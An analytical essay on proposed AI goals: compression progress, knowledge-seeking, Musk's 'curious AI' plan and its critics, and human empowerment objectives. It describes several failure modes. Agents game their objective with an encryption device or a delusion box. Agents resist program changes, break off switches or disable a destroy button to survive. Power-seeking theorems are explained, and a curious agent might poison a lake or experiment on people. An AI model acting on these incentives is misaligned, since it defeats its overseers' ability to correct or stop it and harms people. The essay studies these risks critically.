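A song is boring if the listener has just heard it ten times and has nothing left to learn from it, or if its rhythm is so strange that they can't find a pattern. The best choice is a song with a pattern that the listener doesn't yet know but can pick up quickly. Listeners who have studied twelve-tone music, whose harmonies follow less obvious rules, tend to enjoy it more than those who haven't. A joke connects familiar things in an unexpected way, so they can be described more briefly. When Schmidhuber was learning to juggle, he noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

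The theory explains why static and darkness are both dull, which surprise alone can't explain. But much of the evidence is examples that fit the theory, and Schmidhuber proposes experiments to test whether people feel the most reward when their predictions are improving fastest. Even if they do, that would explain why people seek out art and science, but it wouldn't show that nothing else matters to them. He explicitly sets aside the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, or of a song that reminds someone of a first kiss. An AI that pursued only compression progress would have no reason to value such things.

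The 2008 paper mostly treats curiosity as a means to other goals. Schmidhuber writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he recommends building in curiosity because it helps an agent with limited computing power when outside rewards are rare. He went further in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, where he suggested that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep improving the compression of its sensory data, which he expected to lead to science and art.

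### A million encrypted bits

In the questions after the talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an AI with this goal could do much better by building a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of data and later reveals the key.

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a randomly chosen 128-bit key and sends the result to the AI. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, far too many to try, so the AI has to store the million bits as if they were coin tosses. The device then sends the key. The AI can now replace the million bits with the key and a note that they are encrypted zeros. This saves nearly a million bits, apart from a description of the cipher, which the AI needs to store only once. The device then picks another key and starts again.

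If the agent loses as many points by forgetting something as it gains by relearning it, its total compression progress equals the number of bits it needed to encode its observations when they arrived, minus the number it needs to encode its whole history at the end. The row for planets below assumes that an undiscovered law accounts for 40% of the data.

| Source | Bits on arrival | Bits at the end | Total progress |
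|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| A million coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Measurements of planets | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Encrypted zeros and their key | 1,000,128 | 128 | 1,000,000 |

A sensible compressor uses at most about one bit to encode each bit it receives, so total compression progress can hardly exceed the amount of data received. The device reaches 99.99% of that limit. Science yields less, because a law allows further progress only until the agent has learned it. Once the agent knows Newton's law of gravitation, it can encode a falling apple in few bits from the start, which leaves little to save. With the device, each new key makes the AI ignorant again, so it can repeat the same progress. At 100,000 bits per second, Schmidhuber's rough figure for human sensory input, one round would take ten seconds.

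Science and art produce more compression progress than sitting in the dark, but the highest-scoring state seems to be a room in which a machine sends itself encrypted data and then the key. The AI would have a reason to collect energy and materials, including those in forests, for more devices and wider data connections.

### Can a better definition rule out the device?

One reply is that the AI learns nothing new after the first round because it already knows the trick, but whether this helps depends on how its compressor works. Many compressors read data in order and predict each bit from the ones before it. For these compressors, the key arrives too late to help with that round's encrypted bits, so the AI saves more bits every round when it goes back over its history. A compressor that could look ahead, and had already learned to search for keys, would encode the second round in about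 128 bits as soon as the round was complete. L_old would then equal L_new, so progress would be zero. A careful definition can therefore defeat the simplest version of the device.

Another reply is to count only regularities that the agent finds by its own learning, so that it earns nothing for being given the key. The device could then use a secret but weak key. If only 30 bits of the key are unknown, there are about a billion possibilities, and a computer that tests a billion keys per second finds the right one in about a second. The AI has then found the regularity itself and saved 999,970 bits.

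A stricter rule could count only new methods that improve compression on other kinds of data. Guessing keys would soon stop earning rewards. This is the strongest repair, because the AI would need an endless supply of patterns that require new ideas, and such a supply exists because no single program can find every regularity. An AI that kept discovering these patterns would be doing something close to mathematics, which is much harder to dismiss as worthless than decoding zeros. But it could generate and solve its problems inside a computer, so the forest would be useful only while it offered better problems than the computer could.

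A defender might instead exclude data that the AI has produced itself. The forest would then not have to compete with the device, at least until the AI had understood the forest. But this would also exclude much of what Schmidhuber wanted to explain, since his artists create the patterns they enjoy and his physicists build experiments to produce new data. It is hard to write a rule that allows a particle accelerator and a string quartet but excludes a cipher machine, unless the rule refers to what people find worthwhile.

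The easiest defence is to return to the 2008 paper and use compression progress as only one part of the AI's goal. If the AI also has other work to do, time spent with the device is time taken from that work. The AI's values then have to come from the other goal, and curiosity helps to achieve them.

### Agents that seek knowledge

Information gain is a more robust goal than compression progress, and researchers have studied it as an agent's only goal. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares four idealized agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Each has access to a "delusion box", which can replace what the agent observes with the output of any program it chooses. An agent whose goal is reward programs the box to show the maximum reward. An agent whose goal is correct prediction programs it to show something predictable,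 and so no longer observes the world.

An agent that wants knowledge gains little from using the box to control its own observations, because it already knows what its program will show. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the AI safety organization MIRI, Orseau says that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He suspects that seeking knowledge is the only non-trivial goal with this property.

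The early version of the agent had a defect that Orseau acknowledges in the interview: it could stare at a detuned television forever. It looked for observations that its model considered improbable, which makes sense only if nothing in the world happens by chance. On average, surprise has two parts:

expected surprise = expected information gain + noise

Before the first toss of the coin described earlier, the expected surprise is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.31 bits is information about which coin it is, and 0.50 bits is noise that would remain even if the agent knew which coin it was. After a toss lands tails, the agent knows which coin it has, so any further surprise is noise. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that seeking surprise and seeking information are equivalent in deterministic environments, where there is no noise, but that in other environments noise distracts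 an agent that seeks surprise.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter define an agent that maximizes only information gain. They prove that it does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. In a small grid world where one square shows random patterns, surprise-seeking agents stay by that square while the information-seeking agent explores the rest.

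The encryption device would not interest this agent for long either. With unlimited computing power, the agent could work out a 128-bit key from a few hundred encrypted bits, and once it understood the device, each new random key would be noise. Even if every key counted as a fact worth knowing, a round would be worth 128 bits instead of a million. But a real AI would have limited computing power and might have to estimate information gain from how much its own model changed. By that estimate, a revealed key could count as a large gain, and the device could hold the AI's interest again.

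The idealized agent passes tests that the others fail, so its remaining faults are more informative. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it behaves as its designers intended and stays interested in the real world. They also find that it tries to survive and to prevent changes to its own program, since a modified agent might stop learning. Bostrom would expect much the same of an agent with almost any long-term goal.

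The agent would also choose experiments by how much they reveal, regardless of what they destroy. Suppose two theories about how a lake recovers from poisoning are equally likely. Watching similar lakes for a year would identify the right theory with 90% reliability, for an expected gain of 0.53 bits. Poisoning the lake would settle the question, for a gain of 1 bit. If the agent can do only one of these things, it will poison the lake. If it has time for both, it may watch first, because poisoning could spoil other observations, but it will eventually poison the lake to resolve any remaining uncertainty. It would choose experiments on animals and people in the same way.

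An agent whose goal is to learn has some reason to avoid danger to itself. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would stop learning, but it can avoid only the traps that its model predicts. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, 2020) studies agents that seek reward and explore enough to guarantee near-optimal behaviour eventually in any computable environment. Under an assumption about how dangerous the environment is, such agents are certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen's alternative, called Mentee, explores by following a mentor, more often when it expects to gain more information. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, it did better than both the earlier agents and its own weak mentor. Mentee's goal is still to earn reward, and it uses expected information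 gain to decide when to ask for guidance.

A pure knowledge-seeker may also run out of things to learn. An agent that starts with a million equally likely hypotheses about its environment can gain only about 20 bits by identifying the true one. The limit rises with the number of hypotheses, and with infinitely many there may be no limit that can be set in advance. But once the agent has learned all it can from a lake, a forest or a person, its goal gives it no further reason to preserve them.

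## Would a curious AI keep humans because they are interesting?

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that a curious AI would protect people. He said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". If he is right, an impersonal goal could still be good for humans. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes these remarks and replies to them in detail in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023).

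### Musk's proposal and its premises

Musk offered the plan as an alternative to programming morality into an AI. He distrusted that approach because someone would have to choose whose morality to use, and because the AI might flip from the goal its developers taught it to the opposite goal. People call this flip the Waluigi effect, after the video game character who is Luigi's opposite. Alexander replies that there was little evidence for it, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and it never started praising Hitler. The worry has more support now, because Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it hostile on unrelated subjects. But Alexander also points out that if training tends to produce opposites, training an AI to be curious could produce one that prefers moon dust to cities.

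Musk repeated the argument in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, released on 20 October 2026, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026). In the Chinese translation published by 钛媒体 as *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk says that a curious AI would be willing to support humanity to see how it develops, and that a future with humans on several planets is far more interesting than a universe without humans.

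In the same interview, Musk said that an AI should seek the truth and warned against forcing one to accept contradictions. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep it secret from them, so it decides to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. This is sensible advice, but it gives an AI no reason to value people, since an AI could be completely honest and still want to use the Earth for something else. HAL's plan also satisfies its orders only because they don't require the astronauts to arrive alive.

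Schmidhuber has made a prediction similar to Musk's, that life will fascinate AIs until they understand it. The time limit fits Schmidhuber's theory that interest is compression progress.

For Musk's argument to protect people, four things have to be true:

1. The AI values what is interesting, in roughly the sense that people give the word.
2. Humans are more interesting than anything the AI could put in their place.
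3. The AI can learn what it wants to know about humans only by leaving them alive and free.
4. The AI never loses interest in them.

### Interesting compared with what?

People find gossip, food and music interesting partly because of the kind of animal they are. An AI that sought surprise or information gain might find quite different things interesting. Alexander imagines that the most complex thing about humans is how their fingerprints form, while their food culture is a dull consequence of a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and leave people able to eat only sludge.

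Musk also chooses easy comparisons. He said in 2023 that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars, which is true, but a powerful AI could replace humans with something else on Earth. To be kept for their interest, humans would have to be more interesting than everything it could make from the same materials. Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people. Humans might be at first, but after an AI had studied them for a thousand years, a new intelligent species would probably teach it more.

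Musk may not see every such replacement as a disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk does not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. But in December 2026 Musk said he was still on humanity's side, according to 虎嗅's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to this in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence. They argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free humans produce few truths for the resources they use. This is convincing if the AI would keep humans to do research, since it would be better at research and only about one person in a thousand does it for a living. But Musk sees humans mainly as something for the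 AI to study, and they might be more valuable for that.

A defender can add that an AI with the rest of the solar system would lose very little by leaving Earth to humans, since Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. But an AI that maximizes what it learns has no reason to accept even a small loss. It would leave Earth alone only if people taught it more than computers running on the same sunlight could.

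### Studying people without leaving them free

Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies does the flies little good. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. It might also make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer to compare them, or keep people in tanks and experiment on them. A fictional example of an AI whose interest in people harms them is AM, which Shin (2023) mentions in a news report on Musk's plan. AM is a computer that keeps the last five humans alive and tortures them, possibly for entertainment.

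In the Isaacson interview, Musk offers a gentler comparison. He expects a superintelligence to treat humans roughly as humans treat chimpanzees in the jungle, leaving them to live in their habitat without managing their lives. But chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Laboratories also infected chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses for decades. Their similarity to humans made them more interesting to science, and this interest made their lives worse. People campaigned to end such experiments mostly because they cared about the animals' welfare, and an AI with curiosity as its only goal would not have that motive.

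An AI might not need living people. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand humans, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. If rough simulations took fewer resources, it could use simplified people like the residents of the computer game *SimCity*, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. More detailed simulated people might be conscious, but the AI would have no reason to care whether they were.

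### How long the interest would last

Alexander writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long trapped rats struggle before they drown. He predicts that a superintelligence would scan all humans, destroy the originals and use the scans to learn the general principles of intelligent life. It would then lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

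The comparison with rats is imperfect, because rats don't invent new music or forms of government. A civilization that keeps changing gives an observer something new to learn, so an AI might study it for far longer than any fixed object. This is a good reply to the claim that the AI would soon be finished with humans, but it makes humans' safety depend on how much they change. Musk accepts something similar when discussing the idea that the world is a computer simulation. He told Isaacson that whoever runs such simulations would end the dull ones, so the key for humans is not to become boring. An AI might well find a peaceful and contented society boring, and it could make that society more interesting by starting a war.

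### Knowledge that only free people could provide

The strongest version of Musk's argument is that free people could teach an AI things it could not learn any other way. A rough simulation may leave out what matters. One person's idea can change a whole society, for example by starting a religion, and a simulation as simple as *SimCity* cannot produce such an idea. A simulation detailed enough to do so might use more resources than the society it copies. The AI would also need real people to check its simulations against.

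Interference can spoil the evidence too. In 1960, Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees in the wild and discovered that they make tools, and an AI might likewise learn most about human societies by leaving them alone. It would also have a reason to be cautious, because it could not undo the destruction of humanity and might later think of questions that only humans could have helped to answer.

Suppose an AI expects to gain 5 units of knowledge by covering the Earth with computers. It also thinks there is a 1% chance that free humans will eventually produce something worth 1,000 units that it could not get elsewhere. The expected value of leaving humans alone is 10 units, so the AI leaves them alone. If it later lowers its estimate of the chance to 0.4%, the expected value falls to 4 units and it covers the Earth. Even if its estimate stayed at 1%, it would cover the Earth if scanning everyone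 first preserved 90% of the expected value, because the scans would be worth 9 units and the computers another 5, for a total of 14 instead of 10.

Curiosity would therefore protect humanity only if the knowledge gained from keeping people were worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same resources, and if scans or experiments could not supply most of that knowledge. Both conditions would have to hold for as long as people want to survive. Being unique is not enough, because every patch of gravel is unique too. The conditions could hold, especially for an AI that has only just become powerful and still understands people badly. They become harder to meet as the AI learns more and its simulations improve, so curiosity would protect people less over time.

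### How many people would be enough?

Even an AI that needed free humans might not need eight billion of them. The table shows how much the AI could learn from different numbers of people chosen at random. The middle column gives the usual 95% margin of error for an estimate of how common a trait is, treating even the whole population as a sample of the humans who could exist. The last column gives the expected number of people with a talent that one person in ten million has.

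| People kept | Margin of error (percentage points) | People with the rare talent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 10 |
| 8 billion | 0.001 | 800 |

If the AI mainly wanted to know what humans are typically like, it could learn almost as much from a million people as from eight billion. It would have reason to keep billions only if it valued very rare individuals or wanted to study things that happen only in enormous populations, such as a world economy. Even if it valued rare individuals, it might breed people for rare talents instead of waiting for them to appear.

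People also differ in how interesting they seem to others. *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Musk said in a December 2026 interview that a "lot of people seem like NPCs", the scripted background characters in video games. Musk added that these people are definitely human, but an AI that shared his impression and whose only goal was curiosity would have less reason to protect them. Most ethical systems give a dull person the same right to life as a fascinating one, and Musk's argument gives an AI no reason to do so.

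### Could developers instil the right curiosity?

The discussion so far has assumed that developers can make an AI curious in the way they intend, which Alexander treats as a separate problem. Suppose a company rewards an AI for every action that seems curious, and the AI goes on to find lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune. Several goals could explain this behaviour. The AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and could eventually destroy everything there because an empty solar system is easy to know completely. It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would make the world more complicated. Or it might be drawn to a kind of complexity that random noise has more of than humans do. All these AIs could pass the same tests while they were too weak to act on their goals.

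Alexander thinks curiosity is a particularly risky goal to get slightly wrong, because an AI with almost the right kind of curiosity might want to dissect people. Companies would also get less practice with it, since an obedient AI is useful for office work today and a purely curious one may not be. He recommends aiming for obedience first. Someone could order an obedient AI to be curious and then order it to stop if it started harming people, but nobody could stop an AI whose only goal was curiosity by giving it orders. But developers would have to instil obedience by the same unreliable methods, and whoever gave the orders would have a great deal of power.

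Yudkowsky and Soares see early evidence of the training problem in xAI's chatbot, Grok. In 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the instructions, complained that the fault lay in the underlying model, and later planned to train new versions on cleaner data. The episode is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want, since xAI had instructed a chatbot rather than trained a powerful agent to be curious. But it does show that a company can ask for something close to truth-seeking and get something very different. Mowshowitz reports that xAI's former safety team has since left and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job.

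According to 虎嗅, Musk also suggested in the December interview that an AI could aim to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. Developers would find this goal just as hard to instil, but because it mentions people, an AI that had it would not need to find them interesting to protect them.

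## Empowerment as the goal

In 虎嗅's Chinese version of the interview that opened Tablet's podcast "God Coded", Musk credits his suggestion that an AI maximize humanity's freedom of action to someone at an AI safety meeting in Puerto Rico years earlier. He adds that people should be free to do what they want as long as they don't infringe on others.

Empowerment is researchers' term for a precise quantity that comes close to freedom of action. An AI could maximize its own empowerment or people's, and these goals lead to very different worlds.

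### Thirteen cells and six

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can change what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, borrowing the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information that a sender can get through it. For empowerment, the agent's actions play the part of the message, and the resulting state of the world is what arrives at the other end:

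E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of T actions and S_T is the state that follows them. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. These random choices are only part of the calculation, and the agent can behave differently.

If every sequence of actions has a fixed result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. For example, a robot on an empty 5-by-5 grid might move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, on each turn. From the centre, it can reach 13 cells in two turns, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. From a corner, it can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. A robot that maximized its empowerment would go to the centre and stay there.

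Empowerment is lower when chance affects where the robot ends up. If a slippery floor sent the robot to a random cell whatever it did, it could end up anywhere, but its empowerment would be zero because its actions would make no difference. Empowerment also depends on the number of moves. With eight moves the robot can reach all 25 cells from any starting point, so its empowerment is 4.64 bits in every cell and it gains none by leaving the corner.

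In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a related idea, causal entropic forces. They imagined a force that pushes a system towards states from which its future could unfold in the most ways:

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

S_c is the entropy of the paths that could follow state X within time τ, and T_c sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, a particle drifted to the middle of its box, and a cart swung a pendulum upright and kept it there. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that empowerment is also highest for an upright pendulum. But path entropy counts variety in the future whether or not the agent controls it, so the slippery floor, which lowers empowerment, would not lower path entropy.

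In these examples, both quantities seem to lead to sensible behaviour, but nobody else wants to use the grid, the box or the pendulum.

### An agent that empowers itself

Suppose the robot at the centre of the grid has an off switch, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press it before the robot moves. The robot can't do anything when it is off, so its empowerment falls from 3.70 bits to 0.9 × 3.70 = 3.33 bits. It could regain the lost 0.37 bits by breaking the switch or keeping people out of the room.

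A more capable AI would look for matter it can put into any state it chooses. Computer memory suits this very well, since each memory cell that the AI can set either way adds one bit of empowerment. A forest suits it badly, because trees grow slowly and according to their own biology. People are worse still, since their own choices make the results of the AI's actions less predictable. The highest-scoring state therefore looks like an enormous rewritable memory that the AI has no reason to fill with anything in particular.

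A fixed list of actions limits the score. The robot has five choices per move and 25 possible sequences of two moves, so its score cannot exceed log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits, however the grid is arranged. The limit is much higher for an AI that communicates in text, because a message of 1,000 characters, each one of 64 symbols, can carry 6,000 bits. The AI would reach that limit only if every message had a different effect, and it could get closer by acquiring machines that obeyed its messages.

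Agents with other goals often have reason to seek control as well. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, an agent might face two doors, where the left leads to one final outcome and the right leads to a choice of three. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in many ways, and each assignment gives the agent a different goal. The best outcome is behind the right door in three quarters of the possible assignments, so an agent that plans perfectly goes right for three quarters of these goals. If the left door stands for being switched off, most of the goals favour staying on.

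The theorems assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it finds the best possible plan. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, so that each way of rewarding the smaller set has a counterpart in the larger. The results about final outcomes also require an agent that cares enough about the distant future. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced perfect planning with the weaker condition that changing the agent's settings can redirect it towards different outcomes.

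The word "most" is where the theorems apply least well to real AI. They count every shuffle of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, and training may favour some goals heavily over others. The theorems therefore don't show how often trained AI systems will seek power. This uncertainty doesn't apply to an AI whose terminal goal is its own empowerment, because that goal directly rewards control.

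### Giving the options to people

An obvious repair is to have the AI maximize people's options instead of its own. Christoph Salge and Polani developed this idea in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017). The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. A robot would need a rich understanding of language and human customs to apply them. The paper replaces the law about protection with the human's empowerment, the law about obedience with the influence of the human's actions on the robot, and the law about self-preservation with the robot's own empowerment. A robot could calculate all three from a model of how actions change the world. Salge and Polani tried the idea in small simulations.

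The part of this proposal about humans doesn't mention their welfare or wishes. Its supporters see this as a practical advantage, because an assistant often doesn't know what someone wants. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The robot may open the wrong door if it guesses a person's goal. To increase the person's empowerment, it instead opens B and C, leaving A shut because the person can't fit through it and D because it leads to the same place as C.

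Their method gives the assistant the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human

R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. The test took place on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could help by moving them. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the person's goal. In 100 trials with the person trapped at the centre, the empowering assistant always succeeded, and the person took 4.8 steps on average to reach the goal.

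An assistant that guessed the person's goal did better when it had only two candidates and one was right, succeeding every time in an average of 2.57 steps. It succeeded in 55% of trials when the true goal was not among its two candidates, and in 50% when it treated every cell as a possible goal. In some failures, it put a block on the true goal and the person waited beside the block. The waiting gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again.

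These results make a good case for empowerment when a wrong guess would be harmful. But the person in the test starts out trapped, and almost anything they might want requires getting out. The test therefore provides little evidence about people whose aims conflict with keeping their options open.

Calculating empowerment exactly takes too much computation for live use, so Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the final states that random actions led to. In their study, people steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing site with help from an AI assistant. The assistant learned to stabilize the craft, and people landed it successfully more often.

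Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to more complicated settings in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They measured effective empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about the future, given how that person actually behaves. On the empty grid, a person at the centre who chose each of two moves at random would have 3.54 bits of effective empowerment. This is less than the maximum of 3.70 bits because random moves end in some cells more often than others.

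Their assistant estimates the quantity by training neural networks to predict which future states tend to follow a given situation. One network receives the person's current action as input and another does not. The difference between their predictions shows how much the action matters, and the assistant receives this difference as its reward. The researchers tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a program trained to imitate recorded play standing in for the human cook.

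| Kitchen | New method | Guessing the human's reward | 2020 method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. An assistant using the 2020 method did worse than one that acted at random, so an apparently reasonable estimate of empowerment can lead an assistant to get in the way.

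Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward. For an assistant that looks far enough ahead,

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

where E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward and β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. Raising E therefore raises a floor under J. The proof assumes that, given unlimited time, the person can reach any state, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. J is an average over those goals, so the guarantee covers someone whose wishes could be anything. It gives no promise to a particular person who cares about one thing a great deal.

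### When helping one person hurts another

An assistant that gives one person more options can take options from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment over the next three moves or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander.

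The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability:

| What the assistant could do | Layouts with disempowerment when maximizing empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment when inferring goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
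| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. Some that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner, since freeing someone else did nothing for the user. When assistants could freeze the bystander for three moves, those that inferred goals used this ability whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

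The low figure in the last row probably depends on how empowerment was estimated. Yang and colleagues estimated the user's empowerment by simulating a future in which the bystander moves at random. They suggest that this removed the assistant's incentive to freeze the bystander, because the estimate already included random movement and did not count it as interference. If they are right, another way of estimating empowerment might not protect the bystander.

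A natural remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals, so somebody has to decide how much the user should give up. Myers and colleagues point out that the same method, with a minus sign in front of the empowerment term, would produce an agent that reduces a person's control, which someone could use against political opponents.

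### A fair total

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tried to design an objective for whole populations. They drew on the economist Amartya Sen's view that welfare depends on what people are able to do. In a second paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived most of the formulas from stated principles of fairness and consistency. The AI doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. It considers a wide range of goals that people might have and works through five steps:

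| Step | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | C = probability of reaching a goal, reduced for delay | Judges each possible goal of each person |
| Individual power | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ | Counts the goals within reach, favouring reliable ones |
| Power of everyone now | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) | Gives most weight to the least powerful |
| Long-term power | L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ] | Favours steady power and avoids gambles |
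| Choice of action | Probability of an action ∝ 2^(βQ) | Makes better actions more likely without always taking the best |

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four outcomes that each have a probability of one half, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Ordinary empowerment ignores human error, but C depends on how people behave, including their mistakes and the social norms they follow.

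Fairness becomes an issue when individuals' empowerment is combined into one measure for everyone. If ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 0 bits and the other has 20, P is about 0, even though the pair has more bits in total. It is unclear from Musk's phrase "humanity as a whole" which of these worlds is better, and an AI that maximized the total number of bits would choose the unequal one.

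Setting ξ to 1 gives only limited protection to a person's last remaining choice. When two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other's loss of that bit. With three people, gains to the other two can make up for it. If one person drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 10, P increases from −0.58 to about 0. In general, ξ protects one person's last bit against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others who also started with 1 bit. To protect it against gains to all eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but at ξ = 1 it is too weak to protect everyone's last bit in a large population.

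The formula also has a problem with births and deaths. Every person adds a positive amount to the sum inside the logarithm, so each additional person lowers P unless their presence makes others more powerful. Two people with 10 bits each give P = 9, and adding a third person with 10 bits lowers P to 8.4. If the sum included only living people, the AI could raise P by killing the least powerful. Keeping the dead in the sum with zero power would prevent this, but the AI would still have a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham model a fixed group of humans and expect questions about population and who counts as human to arise at larger scales.

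### Why the AI does not always choose the best action

In the last step of the table, Q is the long-term power, in bits, that the AI expects from an action, and β controls how strongly it prefers actions with a higher Q. Heitzig and Potham set β to 5 in their 2025 experiment. When the Q of two actions differed by one bit, the AI therefore chose the better one 32 times as often as the other, or about 97% of the time. With an infinite β, it would always choose the action with the highest Q.

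The maximization is soft because the AI's model of the world may be wrong and the formula probably misses some aspects of power. An AI that searched for the highest score could find actions that only seem to empower people, another case of Goodhart's law. Occasionally choosing lower-scoring actions also helps the AI improve its model.

Softening works better against small errors than large ones. If two actions have almost the same score, the AI takes each of them often instead of always choosing the one that scores slightly higher. But if an error made a harmful action look 20 bits better than a safe one, the AI would favour the harmful action by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Softening also makes the AI take inferior actions by design. An action that is 3 bits worse than the best has odds of about 1 in 33,000 at each decision, or about 30 times in a million decisions.

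### The behaviour that follows

Heitzig and Potham worked out what such an AI would do in several toy models. It would limit the number of options it gives people, because people make more mistakes when they have many options. The best number is roughly (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. With ζ = 2, a person with b = 3 would get about 19 options. An AI that maximized ordinary empowerment would keep adding options.

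The AI would also sometimes ask people to confirm a command. If a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, their capability in one of the models is 0.89 when the AI obeys at once. One request for confirmation raises this to 0.96, but a second lowers it slightly, because the person may fail to confirm a command they meant. The AI would also make binding commitments about its behaviour, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

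In a model with a pause button and a destroy button, an AI whose goal is human power usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It may disable the pause button too if it thinks its help is very valuable or expects people to press the buttons often. Making human power the goal therefore leaves in place the incentive for self-preservation that Bostrom describes, but makes it depend on the AI's own estimate of its usefulness. People might want to switch the AI off because they think that estimate is wrong.

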